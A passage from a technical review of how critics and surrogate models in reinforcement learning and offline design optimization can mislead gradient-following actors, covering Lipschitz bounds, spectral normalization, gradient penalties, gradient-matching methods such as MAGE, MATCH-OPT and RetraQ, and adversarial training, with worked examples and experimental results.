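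If the evaluator's slope is at most K, the intended objective's slope is at most L, and the evaluator is exact at some data point, then its error at a distance d from that point is at most (K + L)d. With K = L = 2, a false peak at a distance of 0.5 can overstate the true value by at most 2. Without a bound on the evaluator's slope, the peak could have any height.

### Dividing each layer by its largest stretch

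A neural network alternates weight matrices with simple functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU never moves two inputs further apart, so any increase in distance comes from the matrices. A matrix can stretch a vector by at most its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. The network's slope is at most the product of its layers' norms, so three layers with a norm of 3 give a slope of at most 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

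Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its norm. Each layer, and therefore the whole network, then stretches vectors by a factor of at most 1. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), Miyato and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones.

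Computing the norm exactly at every training step would take too long, so programs estimate it by power iteration. They multiply a vector u by W, rescale the result to length 1, and multiply it by the transpose of W. The length of the final vector is the estimate of the norm, and its direction is used as the next u. Each round turns u closer to the direction that W stretches most. For a matrix that stretches one axis by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, starting midway between the axes gives an estimate of 2.86 after one round and 3.00 after two. Because the weights change slowly, one round per training step is enough if it starts from the previous step's vector.

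The product of the layers' norms can be far above the true slope. Suppose one layer stretches the first axis by a factor of 3 and shrinks the second by the same factor, and the next layer does the opposite. If we ignore the ReLU between them, the two layers together leave every vector unchanged, so their joint slope is 1, but the product of their norms is 9. Spectral normalization would divide each layer by its norm of 3, reducing the joint slope to 1/9 even though the bound allows 1.

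Lipschitz architectures avoid this slack by using orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. ReLU doesn't fit this design, because it blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative. Luo and colleagues describe a replacement called GroupSort, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2019. It sorts a layer's outputs within small groups. With groups of two, (3, −1, 2, 5) becomes (−1, 3, 2, 5). Sorting only reorders the numbers, so the gradient keeps its length when it is backpropagated. If all the hidden layers are square and the output weights form a vector of length 1, the input-gradient has length 1 almost everywhere.

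Ordinary training updates would disturb the orthogonality, so the program has to restore it. One method repeats the step

W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)),

which turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one step and 0.995 after two.

### Penalizing gradients at sampled points

A gradient penalty leaves the architecture unchanged and adds a term to the training loss. The version that Gulrajani and colleagues introduced for GANs in 2017 averages

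(‖∇f̂(x)‖ − 1)²

over sampled inputs x, which pulls the gradient's length towards 1 from above and below. It guarantees nothing between the samples.

A penalty computed only at sampled points can miss steep regions. The slope of the earlier rippled critic swings between 1.5 and −0.5. If every sample fell where the slope is −0.5, a penalty that applies only to gradients longer than 1 would be zero. Random sampling would soon reach the steep parts of a single axis, but with many action components, most regions may never contain a sample.

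Some methods for design optimization penalize a different gradient, the one with respect to the surrogate's weights. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*, define sensitivity as the probability that random noise in the weights changes the average prediction over the dataset by more than a set threshold. Their method, BOSS, finds the noise distribution that makes this probability largest and adds the resulting probability to the training loss. They reason that a surrogate whose predictions change easily under such noise is unlikely to be right about designs outside the dataset.

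*Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a second method, IGNITE, which simplifies the measure to the largest change in the average prediction h that any weight change of length ρ can cause. To first order, a weight change δ changes h by ∇h · δ, which is largest when δ points along ∇h. The largest change is therefore about ρ‖∇h‖, and IGNITE trains the surrogate to keep this below a threshold.

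Penalizing the gradient of a surrogate's average prediction with respect to its parameters doesn't bound the slope used to update a design. For the linear surrogate f̂(x) = wx + b, the penalized gradient is (x̄, 1), where x̄ is the average design in the dataset. It doesn't depend on w, so the penalty is the same whether the slope w is 1 or 1,000.

Dao and colleagues added IGNITE to 11 design optimizers on four tasks, two with robot bodies and two with DNA sequences. The best of 128 proposed designs improved in 35 of the 44 combinations of optimizer and task and got worse in four. The improvements averaged about 1.9 points (hundredths of the normalized score), and the largest was 9.6, but many were smaller than the variation between runs. Too tight a threshold made results worse because the surrogate no longer fitted the data. The researchers chose the threshold using true scores on two of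 the four tasks, which may have favored IGNITE there.

### How a steep reward makes the critic steep

A critic can be steep because the reward it learns from is steep. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) studied this in agents that must copy an expert without any reward from the environment. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's states and actions from the agent's, and an actor-critic algorithm uses the discriminator's score as the reward to maximize. If the discriminator separates the two sets too easily, its score can jump between nearly identical actions.

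To see how such jumps reach the critic, suppose the reward changes by at most L_r per unit change in state and action. Suppose also that a small change in the current state and action causes a change at most C times as large in the next state and action. After k steps the change has grown by at most a factor of Cᵏ, and its effect on the return shrinks by γᵏ. Therefore

slope of Q ≤ L_r(1 + γC + γ²C² + …) = L_r/(1 − γC),

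as long as γC is less than 1. With γ = 0.99, the return is at most about twice as steep as the reward if C = 0.5, and about nine times as steep if C = 0.9. If C = 1.1, the sum grows without limit, and the first 50 terms already add up to nearly 800.

Blondé and colleagues prove bounds on the Q-function's slope that depend on the reward's slope, and call the explosive growth "compounding variations". Bounding the reward's slope controls only L_r. The environment and the policy determine C, which can be large when, for example, a small change in torque determines whether a robot falls.

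In their experiments, a gradient penalty on the reward worked better than the other regularizers they tried, and an unconstrained reward did worst. They concluded that the agent could learn nothing without the constraint, at least on their modest hardware. Agents also imitated better when the reward met the constraint more consistently.

A later study by other researchers, which trained more than 500,000 agents, weakens the claim that an explicit constraint is necessary. According to Blondé and colleagues, it found that gradient penalties and spectral normalization were always among the best regularizers, but that weight decay, dropout, and blending training examples could match them. They reply that the other three methods also limit the slope, but less directly. Weight decay in the last layer, for example, keeps the output from changing too sharply. This may be right, but it makes their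 explanation hard to test, because almost any regularizer that works could then count as a slope bound.

### Sharp gradients and unseen actions

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Penalty and Constraint Relaxation*, penalized the critic's action-gradient itself. They started from TD3+BC, an offline version of TD3 whose actor maximizes

α Q̂(s, μ(s))/(average |Q̂|) − ‖μ(s) − a‖²,

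where a is the recorded action and α sets the critic's weight. The second term keeps the actor close to the data. On Walker2d, TD3+BC did well with data from an expert but collapsed when random behavior replaced 30 per cent of it.

Gao and colleagues attribute the collapse to a loop. As the actor improves, it moves away from the poor recorded actions. In states that only the random policy visited, the dataset has no better actions, so the actor chooses unseen ones. The critic's score then becomes extremely steep with respect to the action, which drives the actor to further unseen actions. In their runs, the collapse always followed a period of good performance. During the collapse, the actor moved away from the random policy's actions but stayed close to the expert's. This pattern fits their explanation, but it doesn't establish whether the steep slopes caused the unseen actions or resulted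 from them.

To break the loop, they add to the critic's loss

λ × average of max(0, ‖∇ₐQ̂(s,a)‖ − 1)².

The one-sided penalty is zero for a gradient of length 0.5 and 4λ for one of length 3. Unlike the GAN version, it does not steepen gentle slopes. It made no significant difference whether the penalty used recorded actions, the actor's actions or random ones. Penalizing the gradient with respect to the state worked much worse.

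They justify the penalty with a theorem similar to the bound above, but its stated assumptions limit how much the reward can vary with the action, not with the state. Suppose the reward is 1,000 times the state, the next state equals the action, and the policy always chooses 0. Their formula then gives a maximum slope of 0 with respect to the action, but the true slope is 990 when γ = 0.99.

The table gives average scores for TD3+BC and for TD3BC++, which adds the gradient penalty and also weakens the imitation term for recorded actions that the critic scores poorly.

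| Random data | Walker2d, TD3+BC | Walker2d, TD3BC++ | HalfCheetah, TD3+BC | HalfCheetah, TD3BC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 104.5 | 102.9 | 105.3 | 105.9 |
| 10% | 98.8 | 104.1 | 101.5 | 105.1 |
| 30% | 14.2 | 104.3 | 98.4 | 103.8 |
| 50% | 8.6 | 104.4 | 90.1 | 105.2 |
| 70% | 19.6 | 100.2 | 67.6 | 99.8 |

Gao and colleagues tested each change separately on Walker2d. With 30 or 50 per cent random data, the penalty alone prevented complete collapse, and adding the second change restored expert-level scores. With 10 per cent, there was no collapse, and the second change was effective alone. On 16 datasets for a simulated robot hand, the two changes raised TD3+BC's average from 74 to 116, but implicit Q-learning, which has neither, averaged 123.

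The penalty may work partly by making the actor imitate the data more closely. At the actor's optimum, the critic's pull balances the pull toward the recorded action, so the distance between the chosen and recorded actions is α × slope/(2 × average |Q̂|). With α = 4, an average score of 200 and a slope of at most 1, this distance is at most 0.01, so the actor would almost copy the data.

But copying alone can't explain the final scores, because plain imitation scored only 0.8 on Walker2d with 30 per cent random data. The second change relies on the critic to identify which recorded actions are worth copying. In one plotted example, a critic trained with the penalty distinguished expert actions from random ones much more accurately than a critic trained without it. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from better scores for recorded actions, not only from a safer slope.

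### Less exploitation or easier training

Limiting the critic's slope could keep false peaks low, leaving the actor less to exploit. It could also make the critic easier to train, in which case it should improve even agents that never follow the critic's slope.

*Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues, 2021) tested spectral normalization on 54 Atari games. The agents choose the highest-scoring action from a short list, so a better action-gradient can't explain any gain, though this choice can still exploit overrated actions. Normalizing only the layer before the output raised a standard agent's mean score from 358 to 720 (human performance is 100) and its median from 119 to 178. The same change raised the mean score of C51, a stronger agent, from 779 to 1,073. Rainbow, which adds several algorithmic improvements to C51, had scored 855.

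They then checked whether the normalized critics were less steep. For 2,400 agents trained on simplified games, they recorded the largest gradient norm with respect to the state over 100,000 steps of play. Normalizing some of the layers often left the network as steep as before or made it steeper, yet performance still improved. Steepness was strongly related to performance in one game and unrelated in another. A carefully tuned gradient penalty usually hurt performance and at best made no difference.

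In their most informative experiment, they left the network unnormalized and instead divided the gradient of the training loss by the norms that spectral normalization would have used. This recovered the improvement without limiting the critic's slope. It helped even when they included the norms of all the hidden layers, a setting in which networks with spectral normalization failed to train.

The explanation involves Adam, the optimizer that computes the updates. Its step is roughly proportional to

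g/(√v + ε),

where g is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant. If ρ is the product of the norms, dividing every gradient by ρ turns the step into

g/(√v + ρε).

Suppose g and √v are both 0.001 and ε is 0.0001. The ratio is 0.91 when ρ = 1 but 0.27 when ρ = 27. If g and √v are both 0.1, the ratio falls only from about 1 to 0.97. The division therefore mainly slows updates to weights with small gradients, and more so as the norms grow during training. Multiplying ε by ρ directly worked about as well. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) reports on the same approach and concludes, more cautiously, that smoothness alone does not explain the effect.

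Step-size control explains the Atari results well, but in continuous control the actor follows the critic's slope. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) compared 64 versions of SAC on 14 simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds for each version. The versions combined corrections to the critic's scores, such as taking the lower of two critics' estimates, with general network regularizers and methods that keep a network able to learn, such as periodically resetting its weights.

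The general methods usually helped more than the score corrections. Spectral normalization and layer normalization also reduced overestimation more than the methods designed for that purpose. Across the two benchmarks, overestimation was the measure most strongly associated with low returns, except on a group of difficult tasks with simulated dogs. If a slope bound reduces exploitation, we would expect both less overestimation and higher returns.

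But resetting the weights, which doesn't limit the slope, also reduced overestimation. Layer normalization doesn't limit the slope either. Its rescaling limits how high the score can go for given output weights, but it magnifies small differences when the units in a layer have almost equal activity, so the score can still change very steeply. The reduction in overestimation therefore can't be credited to slope bounds in general. In the hardest tasks, returns were lower when the critic's gradients were large, but Nauman and colleagues used those gradients to measure whether the network could still learn, not how steeply its score varied with the action.

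The best choice depended on the task. Layer normalization was essential for the simulated dogs but did poorly on MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks, where spectral normalization did best. Taking the minimum of two critics helped with walking and running but clearly hurt performance on MetaWorld. The experiments used only SAC, with measurements such as the robot's joint positions as input, not images.

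The more recent *Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Garbers, 2026) changed the critic's singular values without bounding its slope. It penalized the entropy of each layer's singular values, which is high when many directions contribute equally. Multiplying all the singular values by 10 leaves this entropy unchanged but makes the layer ten times as steep. In 180 TD3 runs without the penalty, lower entropy correlated with higher returns, but the runs also differed in learning rate, weight decay and initial weights. With the penalty, TD3's return on HalfCheetah rose from −789 to −712 at the best setting, well within the error for two seeds, and its return on Walker2d fell slightly. Errors in the critic's values did not reliably shrink, so the experiment gives little support to either explanation.

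### When the bound is too tight

If the intended objective is steeper than the bound allows, an evaluator can't fit it correctly, however much data it has. If two inputs a distance d apart have true values that differ by Ld, an evaluator with a smaller bound, K, can give them scores that differ by at most Kd, so at least one score must be wrong by (L − K)d/2 or more. For example, if the true return rises by 1 over an action range of 0.1, its average slope there is 10, and an evaluator with a bound of 1 must be wrong by at least 0.45 somewhere in that range. Like averaging over nearby actions, the bound flattens real peaks as well as false ones.

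Gogianu and colleagues found that normalizing every layer hurt performance, and they point out that the true return often changes abruptly. In Pong, a movement that is harmless when the ball is far away may lose the point when the ball is close to the paddle. They therefore normalized only a few layers, which gives up the guaranteed limit on the whole network's steepness. A suitable limit also depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes the true return ten times as steep, so a fixed limit of 1, as in Gao and colleagues' penalty, can be loose in one task and far too strict in another.

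Loosening the bound removes this problem but weakens the protection. K must be at least L to allow a correct fit, so the smallest error bound that can be guaranteed at a distance d from accurate data is 2Ld. With L = 10, an action 0.5 from the nearest accurate score could still be overrated by 10. Practical bounds may be looser still. Gogianu and colleagues cite work on adversarial robustness in which the best limits for individual layers ranged from 2 to 50. These limits multiply across layers, so a three-layer network could have a slope of up to 8 at the low end of that range and 125,000 at the high end.

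## Correcting the direction of the gradient

A slope bound limits the length of an evaluator's gradient, but an actor goes wrong when the gradient points in the wrong direction. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the evaluator adds a spurious term, 2a₂, to the intended objective J. Halving the evaluator's score also halves its gradient, so it meets a bound half as large. But ascent still follows the line (s, 2s), and J still peaks at 0.1 along it.

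### When a lower slope also means a better direction

Many training procedures cancel a change of scale. Adam divides each component of the gradient by its recent size, so halving the score leaves the step almost unchanged. This scaling can change the step's direction, but it does so in the same way for the original and halved scores. TD3+BC similarly divides the critic's score by its average absolute value.

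Scale does matter if training also penalizes leaving the starting point. Suppose the actor maximizes

cQ̂ − ‖a‖²/2,

where c scales the evaluator's score. Ascent from the origin still follows the line (s, 2s), but it now stops at s = c/(c + 1). A quarter of the original score happens to stop it exactly at the peak of J. Keeping the full score and making the penalty four times as strong would do the same.

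| What the actor climbs | Path | Highest J on the path | J where ascent ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| J + 2a₂ | (s, 2s) | 0.10 | −1.50 |
| Half of J + 2a₂ | (s, 2s) | 0.10 | −1.50 |
| J + 2a₂, with the penalty | (s, 2s), up to s = 1/2 | 0.10 | −0.13 |
| Half of J + 2a₂, with the penalty | (s, 2s), up to s = 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| J + a₂ | (s, s) | 0.25 | 0 |

Only the last row, which halves the spurious term alone, has a different path. For a spurious term ba₂, the highest J on the path is 0.5/(1 + b²). This equals the best possible J, 0.5, times the squared cosine of the initial angle between the true gradient and the evaluator's. It doesn't depend on the gradient's length.

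A network trained under a slope bound can do better than a rescaled one, because it must also fit the data. In the example, data on the line a₂ = 0 fix the slope along a₁, which is 1 at the origin. The spurious slope at the origin must therefore be zero if the bound is 1, and can be at most √(1.5² − 1²), or about 1.1, if the bound is 1.5. Near the best action the true slope is almost zero, so the spurious slope can be almost as large as the bound.

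The bound helps here because the spurious slope, 2, is steeper than the real one, 1. In general, slope bounds improve the direction only if the spurious components of the gradient are steeper than the real ones.

Pixel noise meets this condition. A color image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers. Suppose a noise pattern that shifts each number by 0.01 raises the score by one point, and turning a mouse into a cat, which shifts each number by 0.3, also raises it by one point. The noise moves the image a distance of 8.9 and the change to a cat moves it 266, so the slope is 30 times as steep for the noise. Limiting the slope to 0.004 still allows the full point for the cat but allows only 0.04 points for the noise.

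Limiting how much a reward model's score can change per changed word does not remove a mild, steady preference for length. Suppose the model rightly gives 2 points for correcting one wrong word and wrongly gives 0.01 for each extra word. Adding 300 words then earns 3 points, more than the correction. A bound of 0.5 points per changed word would cut the reward for the correction to 0.5 and leave the reward for length unchanged, so the gradient would point even more towards length. A preference for length was one of the errors that remained in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles.

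### Learning the slope through a model of the dynamics

A method that corrects the direction itself needs some information about the true slope, which records of rewards don't contain directly. D'Oro and Jaśkowski obtain it from a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. Their algorithm is called MAGE (Model-based Action-Gradient-Estimator Policy Optimization), and its starting point is the bound

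error in the policy gradient ≤ L/(1 − γ) × average over visited states of ‖∂e/∂a‖,

where e is the critic's value error and L limits how much the actor's output changes per unit change in its parameters. Because the true return is unknown, MAGE replaces e with the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the critic's training target and its score:

δ = r(s,a) + γQ̂(s′, μ(s′)) − Q̂(s,a).

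The action affects this error in three places, through the reward, the next state and the critic's current score. Its slope is therefore

∂δ/∂a = ∂r/∂a + γ(∂s′/∂a) × V′ − ∂Q̂/∂a,

where V′ is the slope of Q̂(s′, μ(s′)) with respect to the next state. The first two terms together are the slope that the critic should have.

A recorded transition gives the next state that followed one action, but not how that state would have changed with a slightly different action (∂s′/∂a). MAGE estimates this derivative by differentiating its dynamics model, an ensemble of eight networks that predict the next state.

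The sign of the target slope can depend on the model's estimate of how the action changes the next state. Suppose each extra unit of torque lowers the reward by 0.2 and moves the next state by 0.1, and V′ is 5. With γ = 0.99, the target slope is −0.2 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 5, or about 0.3. If the model estimated the effect on the next state as 0.03 instead of 0.1, the target slope would be about −0.05, and the critic would learn that more torque is harmful.

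MAGE trains the critic to minimize

‖∂δ/∂a‖ + λ|δ|,

with λ = 0.2 in the main experiments. The second term is the usual value error, and the method fails without it. On a simulated pendulum, a critic trained on the gradient term alone quickly became almost flat in every state, even with the true dynamics in place of the learned model. D'Oro and Jaśkowski did not find the cause.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski also used the pendulum's true dynamics to measure gradient error directly, with a fixed, randomly initialized actor. MAGE's critic steadily approached the true action-gradient, while a critic trained only on values failed completely to predict it. This is direct evidence that training only on values can leave the gradient wrong, although it comes from four runs on one easy task. As they point out, it is puzzling that critics with such poor gradients still train reasonably good policies.

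Using a learned dynamics model on simulated robots, MAGE learned at least as fast as every baseline over the first 100,000 steps. One baseline used the same kind of model to generate extra experience but trained its critic only on values, so the extra data can't explain MAGE's advantage over it. The main benefit was learning in fewer steps. On HalfCheetah, MAGE reached a return of 9,661 within 3 million steps, and ordinary TD3 reached 9,637 within 10 million. Training the critic on gradients roughly doubled the computing time compared with the value-only baseline.

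MAGE's slope information can only be as accurate as the slope of its dynamics model. The original problem recurs there, because the model learns to predict next states, not how they vary with the action. Its slope is likely to be unreliable around contact, where a small change in torque can decide whether a foot touches the ground. In one test, replacing the ensemble with a single small network lowered MAGE's returns, but using a moderately smaller ensemble did not. MAGE also needs the slope of the reward, which the main experiments took from the known reward formula. A learned reward model did almost as well.

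### Slopes that vary at random

In a noisy environment, the same action can lead to different next states, and the gradient of the return with respect to the action varies with them. *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) extends MAGE to learn the whole distribution of these gradients. Its critic takes random noise as an extra input and produces many possible returns for an action. Differentiating each return gives a matching sample of the gradient. A learned world model generates random next states and rewards, and the critic is trained to produce pairs of return and gradient that resemble those computed through the world model. The actor then follows the gradient of the average return.

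Their version of MAGE's bound replaces ‖∂e/∂a‖ with the Wasserstein distance between the true and learned distributions of slopes, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. This distance is never smaller than the difference between the two average slopes, and the actor uses only the average. Matching the distributions is therefore sufficient for a correct policy gradient but not necessary, so the case for preferring this method to MAGE depends on the experiments, not the bound.

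Debes and Tuytelaars also proved that repeated updates converge if γκ is less than 1, where κ measures how strongly the dynamics and the policy amplify small changes. A similar condition kept the slope of the return finite in the discussion of steep rewards. With κ = 1.1, γ would have to be below 0.91, and a reward 25 steps away would then count less than a tenth as much as an immediate one. If the physics itself amplifies small changes, they see no remedy except a lower γ.

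The tests covered six simulated robots with ten random seeds each. Without added noise, the method only matched the baselines, one of which was a version of TD3 that does not train on gradients. With all observations in an episode multiplied by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, it beat every competitor on three of the six robots, while MAGE's returns dropped severely on Walker2d and Humanoid. With random disturbances to positions and velocities, the method again won on three of the six.

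These results suggest that MAGE's slopes become unreliable when outcomes are random. They don't show how accurate the new critic's slopes are, because the robot experiments measured only returns. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each update needs many samples and gradients.

### Learning the slope from pairs of designs

An engineer with a table of past designs has no dynamics to differentiate, and can't test a slightly altered design to see how its quality changes. *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching* (Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues, 2024) introduces MATCH-OPT, which estimates the slope from differences between recorded designs.

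They first asked how much a wrong slope can cost. Start two searches at the same design, one following the true gradient and the other the surrogate's. If the two gradients differ by at most G anywhere, each step of size η adds at most ηG to the distance between the searches. The distance that has already built up grows by a factor of at most 1 + ηM per step, where M limits how fast the true slope changes. If the true objective has a slope of at most L, then after m steps

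difference in true quality ≤ mηL(1 + ηM)^(m−1) × G.

A shorter search has a smaller bound only because it moves less, and Hoang and colleagues note that it also ends further from the best design. For a fixed search, the bound depends on the surrogate only through G, the largest gradient error anywhere in the design space, including regions with no data to limit that error.

The true gradient is unobserved, but its average along a line is not. For two designs x and x′ with measured qualities z and z′,

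z′ − z = (x′ − x) · (average of the true gradient on the line from x to x′).

MATCH-OPT puts the surrogate's gradient into the right-hand side and penalizes the squared difference between the two sides. It sorts the designs into bins by quality and draws one from each to form a sequence of rising quality, like the path of a successful search. Neighboring designs in the sequence serve as the pairs. The training loss also includes the ordinary error in the surrogate's values.

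This loss contains less information about the gradient than it seems to. The surrogate f̂ obeys the same identity as the true objective, so the right-hand side equals f̂(x′) − f̂(x). Matching average gradients between two designs is therefore the same as matching the difference between their values. It ignores a constant offset, which is harmless to the search, but it adds no measurement of the slope in directions in which the data don't vary. In the two-dimensional example, every pair of data points lies on the line a₂ = 0, and the evaluator with the spurious term 2a₂ would have a loss of exactly zero. (In practice the program averages the surrogate's gradient at six points on each line, so it also penalizes some ripples between the two designs.)

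Hoang and colleagues tested MATCH-OPT on six tasks from Design-Bench, a collection of offline design problems. The table compares it with plain gradient ascent on a surrogate fitted to values. Each method produced 128 designs, and a score of 1 corresponds to the best design in a larger, hidden dataset.

| Task | Best design, plain ascent | Best design, MATCH-OPT | Median design, plain ascent | Median design, MATCH-OPT |
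|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot body | 0.271 | 0.931 | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| D'Kitty robot body | 0.895 | 0.957 | 0.742 | 0.887 |
| Hopper controller | 0.780 | 1.572 | 0.089 | 0.393 |
| Superconductor | 0.699 | 0.732 | 0.641 | 0.439 |
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.954 | 0.977 | 0.510 | 0.594 |
| DNA, 10 letters | 0.966 | 0.924 | 0.794 | 0.720 |

Among ten methods, MATCH-OPT had the best average rank for both the best design (2.8) and the median one (3.5), although it came first on only one task in each ranking. Its gains on Ant and Hopper are large, but their cause is uncertain because it differs from plain ascent in both its gradient loss and its rising sequences of designs, and no experiment tested the sequences without the gradient loss.

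A separate test measured gradient error on a four-dimensional mathematical function. MATCH-OPT and ordinary regression did equally well on inputs distributed like the training data, and MATCH-OPT did better as the test distribution shifted. However, the shifted inputs lay closer to the center of the training data, whereas gradient ascent tends to go beyond its edge.

Pairs of designs provide little information when the dataset is small. In *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) kept only the worst 1 per cent of each dataset. MATCH-OPT's average rank among ten methods was then 6.9, behind plain gradient ascent at 5.2. It still beat plain ascent on both robot-body tasks but lost to it on all four tasks with DNA or RNA sequences.

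OptBias, the method the paper proposes, fits smooth random functions to the few remaining data points, trains by gradient matching on those functions, and then fine-tunes on the real data. Its average rank was 1.3. Most of its information about the slope comes from the assumption that the real objective resembles the smooth functions, not from the measurements.

### Filtering out slopes that the data don't determine

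An algorithm can also ignore the missing part of the slope instead of learning it. *RetraQ* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a proof that generalizes the two-dimensional example. If two critics agree everywhere on a patch of the data manifold, their slopes along the manifold must also agree there, but their slopes perpendicular to it can differ by any amount.

Real data don't lie exactly on the manifold, which limits the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. If all recorded actions lie within a distance δ of the manifold, two critics whose scores differ by at most ε on those actions can still have slopes perpendicular to the manifold that differ by ε/δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the slopes can differ by 10. The undetected error can therefore be larger when the data lie closer to the manifold.

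RetraQ finds the manifold's directions with a flow policy trained to imitate the dataset. It freezes the policy and treats a finished action as if it were only nine-tenths finished. It shrinks the action a to 0.9a and lets the flow complete it in one step:

R(s,a) = 0.9a + 0.1v(s, 0.9a),

where v is the direction in which the flow moves an action at that stage. Near the data, R moves an action roughly to the closest point on the manifold. The matrix of R's derivatives, J_R, therefore keeps movements along the manifold and shrinks perpendicular ones. Each update uses R twice:

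g̃ = J_R ∇ₐQ̂(s,a), and then a⁺ = R(s, a + ηg̃).

In the two-dimensional example, an ideal R would map (a₁, a₂) to (a₁, 0). The filter would turn the evaluator's gradient, (1 − a₁, 2 − a₂), into (1 − a₁, 0), and ascent would end at the best action, where J = 0.5. The second use of R matters when the manifold curves. If the data lie on a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.5 along the tangent ends 0.12 outside the circle, and R maps the action back onto it.

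Liu and colleagues tested both parts on an artificial problem with 16 action components and a known manifold. Following the raw gradient led to a point where the critic predicted an objective of 1.50, but the true value was −16.8. With the filter alone, the prediction was 0.68 and the true value was −0.58. When R corrected the end point, the predicted and true values differed by at most 0.07, with or without the filter.

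They then compared the parts on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with three seeds per method. The table gives success rates in per cent after online training that started from an imitation policy.

| Method | Spatial tasks | Goal tasks | Object tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.3 | 69.0 | 55.3 |
| Raw gradient | 59.3 | 67.9 | 56.6 |
| Filter only | 63.5 | 70.9 | 57.8 |
| Raw gradient, end point corrected | 75.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 |
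| RetraQ | 78.1 | 81.3 | 66.4 |

Most of the gain came from returning the action to the data. Correcting the gradient's direction added another 2 to 4 points, which is within the variation between seeds.

Two further tasks help separate the effect of the gradient's direction from that of its length. On a cube-moving task, filtering cut the gradient's length by more than half but barely changed its direction (the cosine was 0.99). RetraQ scales its steps so that the critic moves actions by a fixed distance, which cancels any change in length. Success was 98.8 per cent with the filter and 99.0 without, although rates that high leave little room for improvement. On a task with a can, the filter turned the gradient by about 45 degrees, and success was 70.3 per cent with it and 67.0 without. These results are what we would expect if only direction matters, but the 95 per cent interval for the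 difference on the can task runs from −2.0 to 8.7 points, which includes zero.

Liu and colleagues also collected better evidence about the slope on a real robot that plugs in a phone charger. They returned the robot to nearly the same situation many times, varied its next second of movement, and recorded whether the plug went in, whereas ordinary recordings contain one action per state. The 270 usable trials were enough for only a very simple critic, linear in the average shift of three joints. Critics with richer inputs fitted the trials better but did worse in situations held out from training.

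With the simple critic, RetraQ raised success from 55.0 to 76.7 per cent over 60 trials without retraining the policy. Applying R without a critic gave 58.3 per cent, and an unfiltered critic step followed by R gave 73.3 per cent. The critic's direction was therefore useful, while the filter itself added two successes in 60 trials.

The filter weakens as the number of action components grows. In the artificial problems, it removed more than 90 per cent of the perpendicular slope with up to 32 components at most settings, but only 3 to 16 per cent with 512. Robots that plan many movements at once can need hundreds of components. Training the flow policy longer might help, since Liu and colleagues kept the training budget fixed as the number of components grew. RetraQ also has trouble with repeated offline training. Over three rounds on LIBERO without new experience, its performance fell more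 than that of two of its competitors.

Even a perfect filter discards real slopes along with spurious ones. If the term 2a₂ in the example were part of the intended objective, the best action would be (1, 2), with a value of 2.5, but RetraQ would still stop at (1, 0), with a value of 0.5. The data on the line a₂ = 0 are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them would require new experience away from the line. The filter also doesn't correct errors along the manifold. Long summaries are as realistic as short ones, so a similar filter for text would not remove a reward model's preference for length.

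## Adversarially trained classifiers and gradients that look right to people

Adversarial training changes what the evaluator learns, whereas RetraQ leaves the critic as it is and filters its gradient. Researchers developed adversarial training to protect image classifiers from tiny, deliberate changes to their inputs, and then noticed that the gradients of the protected classifiers look meaningful to people. A classifier serves as an evaluator when an algorithm changes an image to raise the classifier's score for one class, such as "cat". The intended objective is an image that really shows a cat.

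### Training on the worst nearby input

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss L, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label y a low probability. Adversarial training first lets an attacker add to each input x the most harmful perturbation δ within a radius ε:

min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ)],

where θ stands for the network's weights. Programs approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). They move δ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, pull it back to the radius if it has grown too large, and repeat this a few times. Then they update the weights so that the network gives the perturbed image its original label.

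For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. Let the score be w·x and the label +1 or −1, so that the margin y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right. If the attacker may change each feature by up to ε, the best attack shifts every feature against the sign of its weight. This lowers the margin by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

The weights are also the score's input-gradient, so here adversarial training acts as a penalty on steepness.

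Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem that shows the effect on individual features. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95 per cent of the time and −y otherwise. Each of many weak features equals a small multiple of y plus normal noise with standard deviation 1. Suppose there are 1,600 weak features and the multiple is 0.1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 1/40, so the sign of the average is right more than 99.99 per cent of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.2 can move the expected average from 0.1y to −0.1y, which makes the sign almost always wrong. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong feature.

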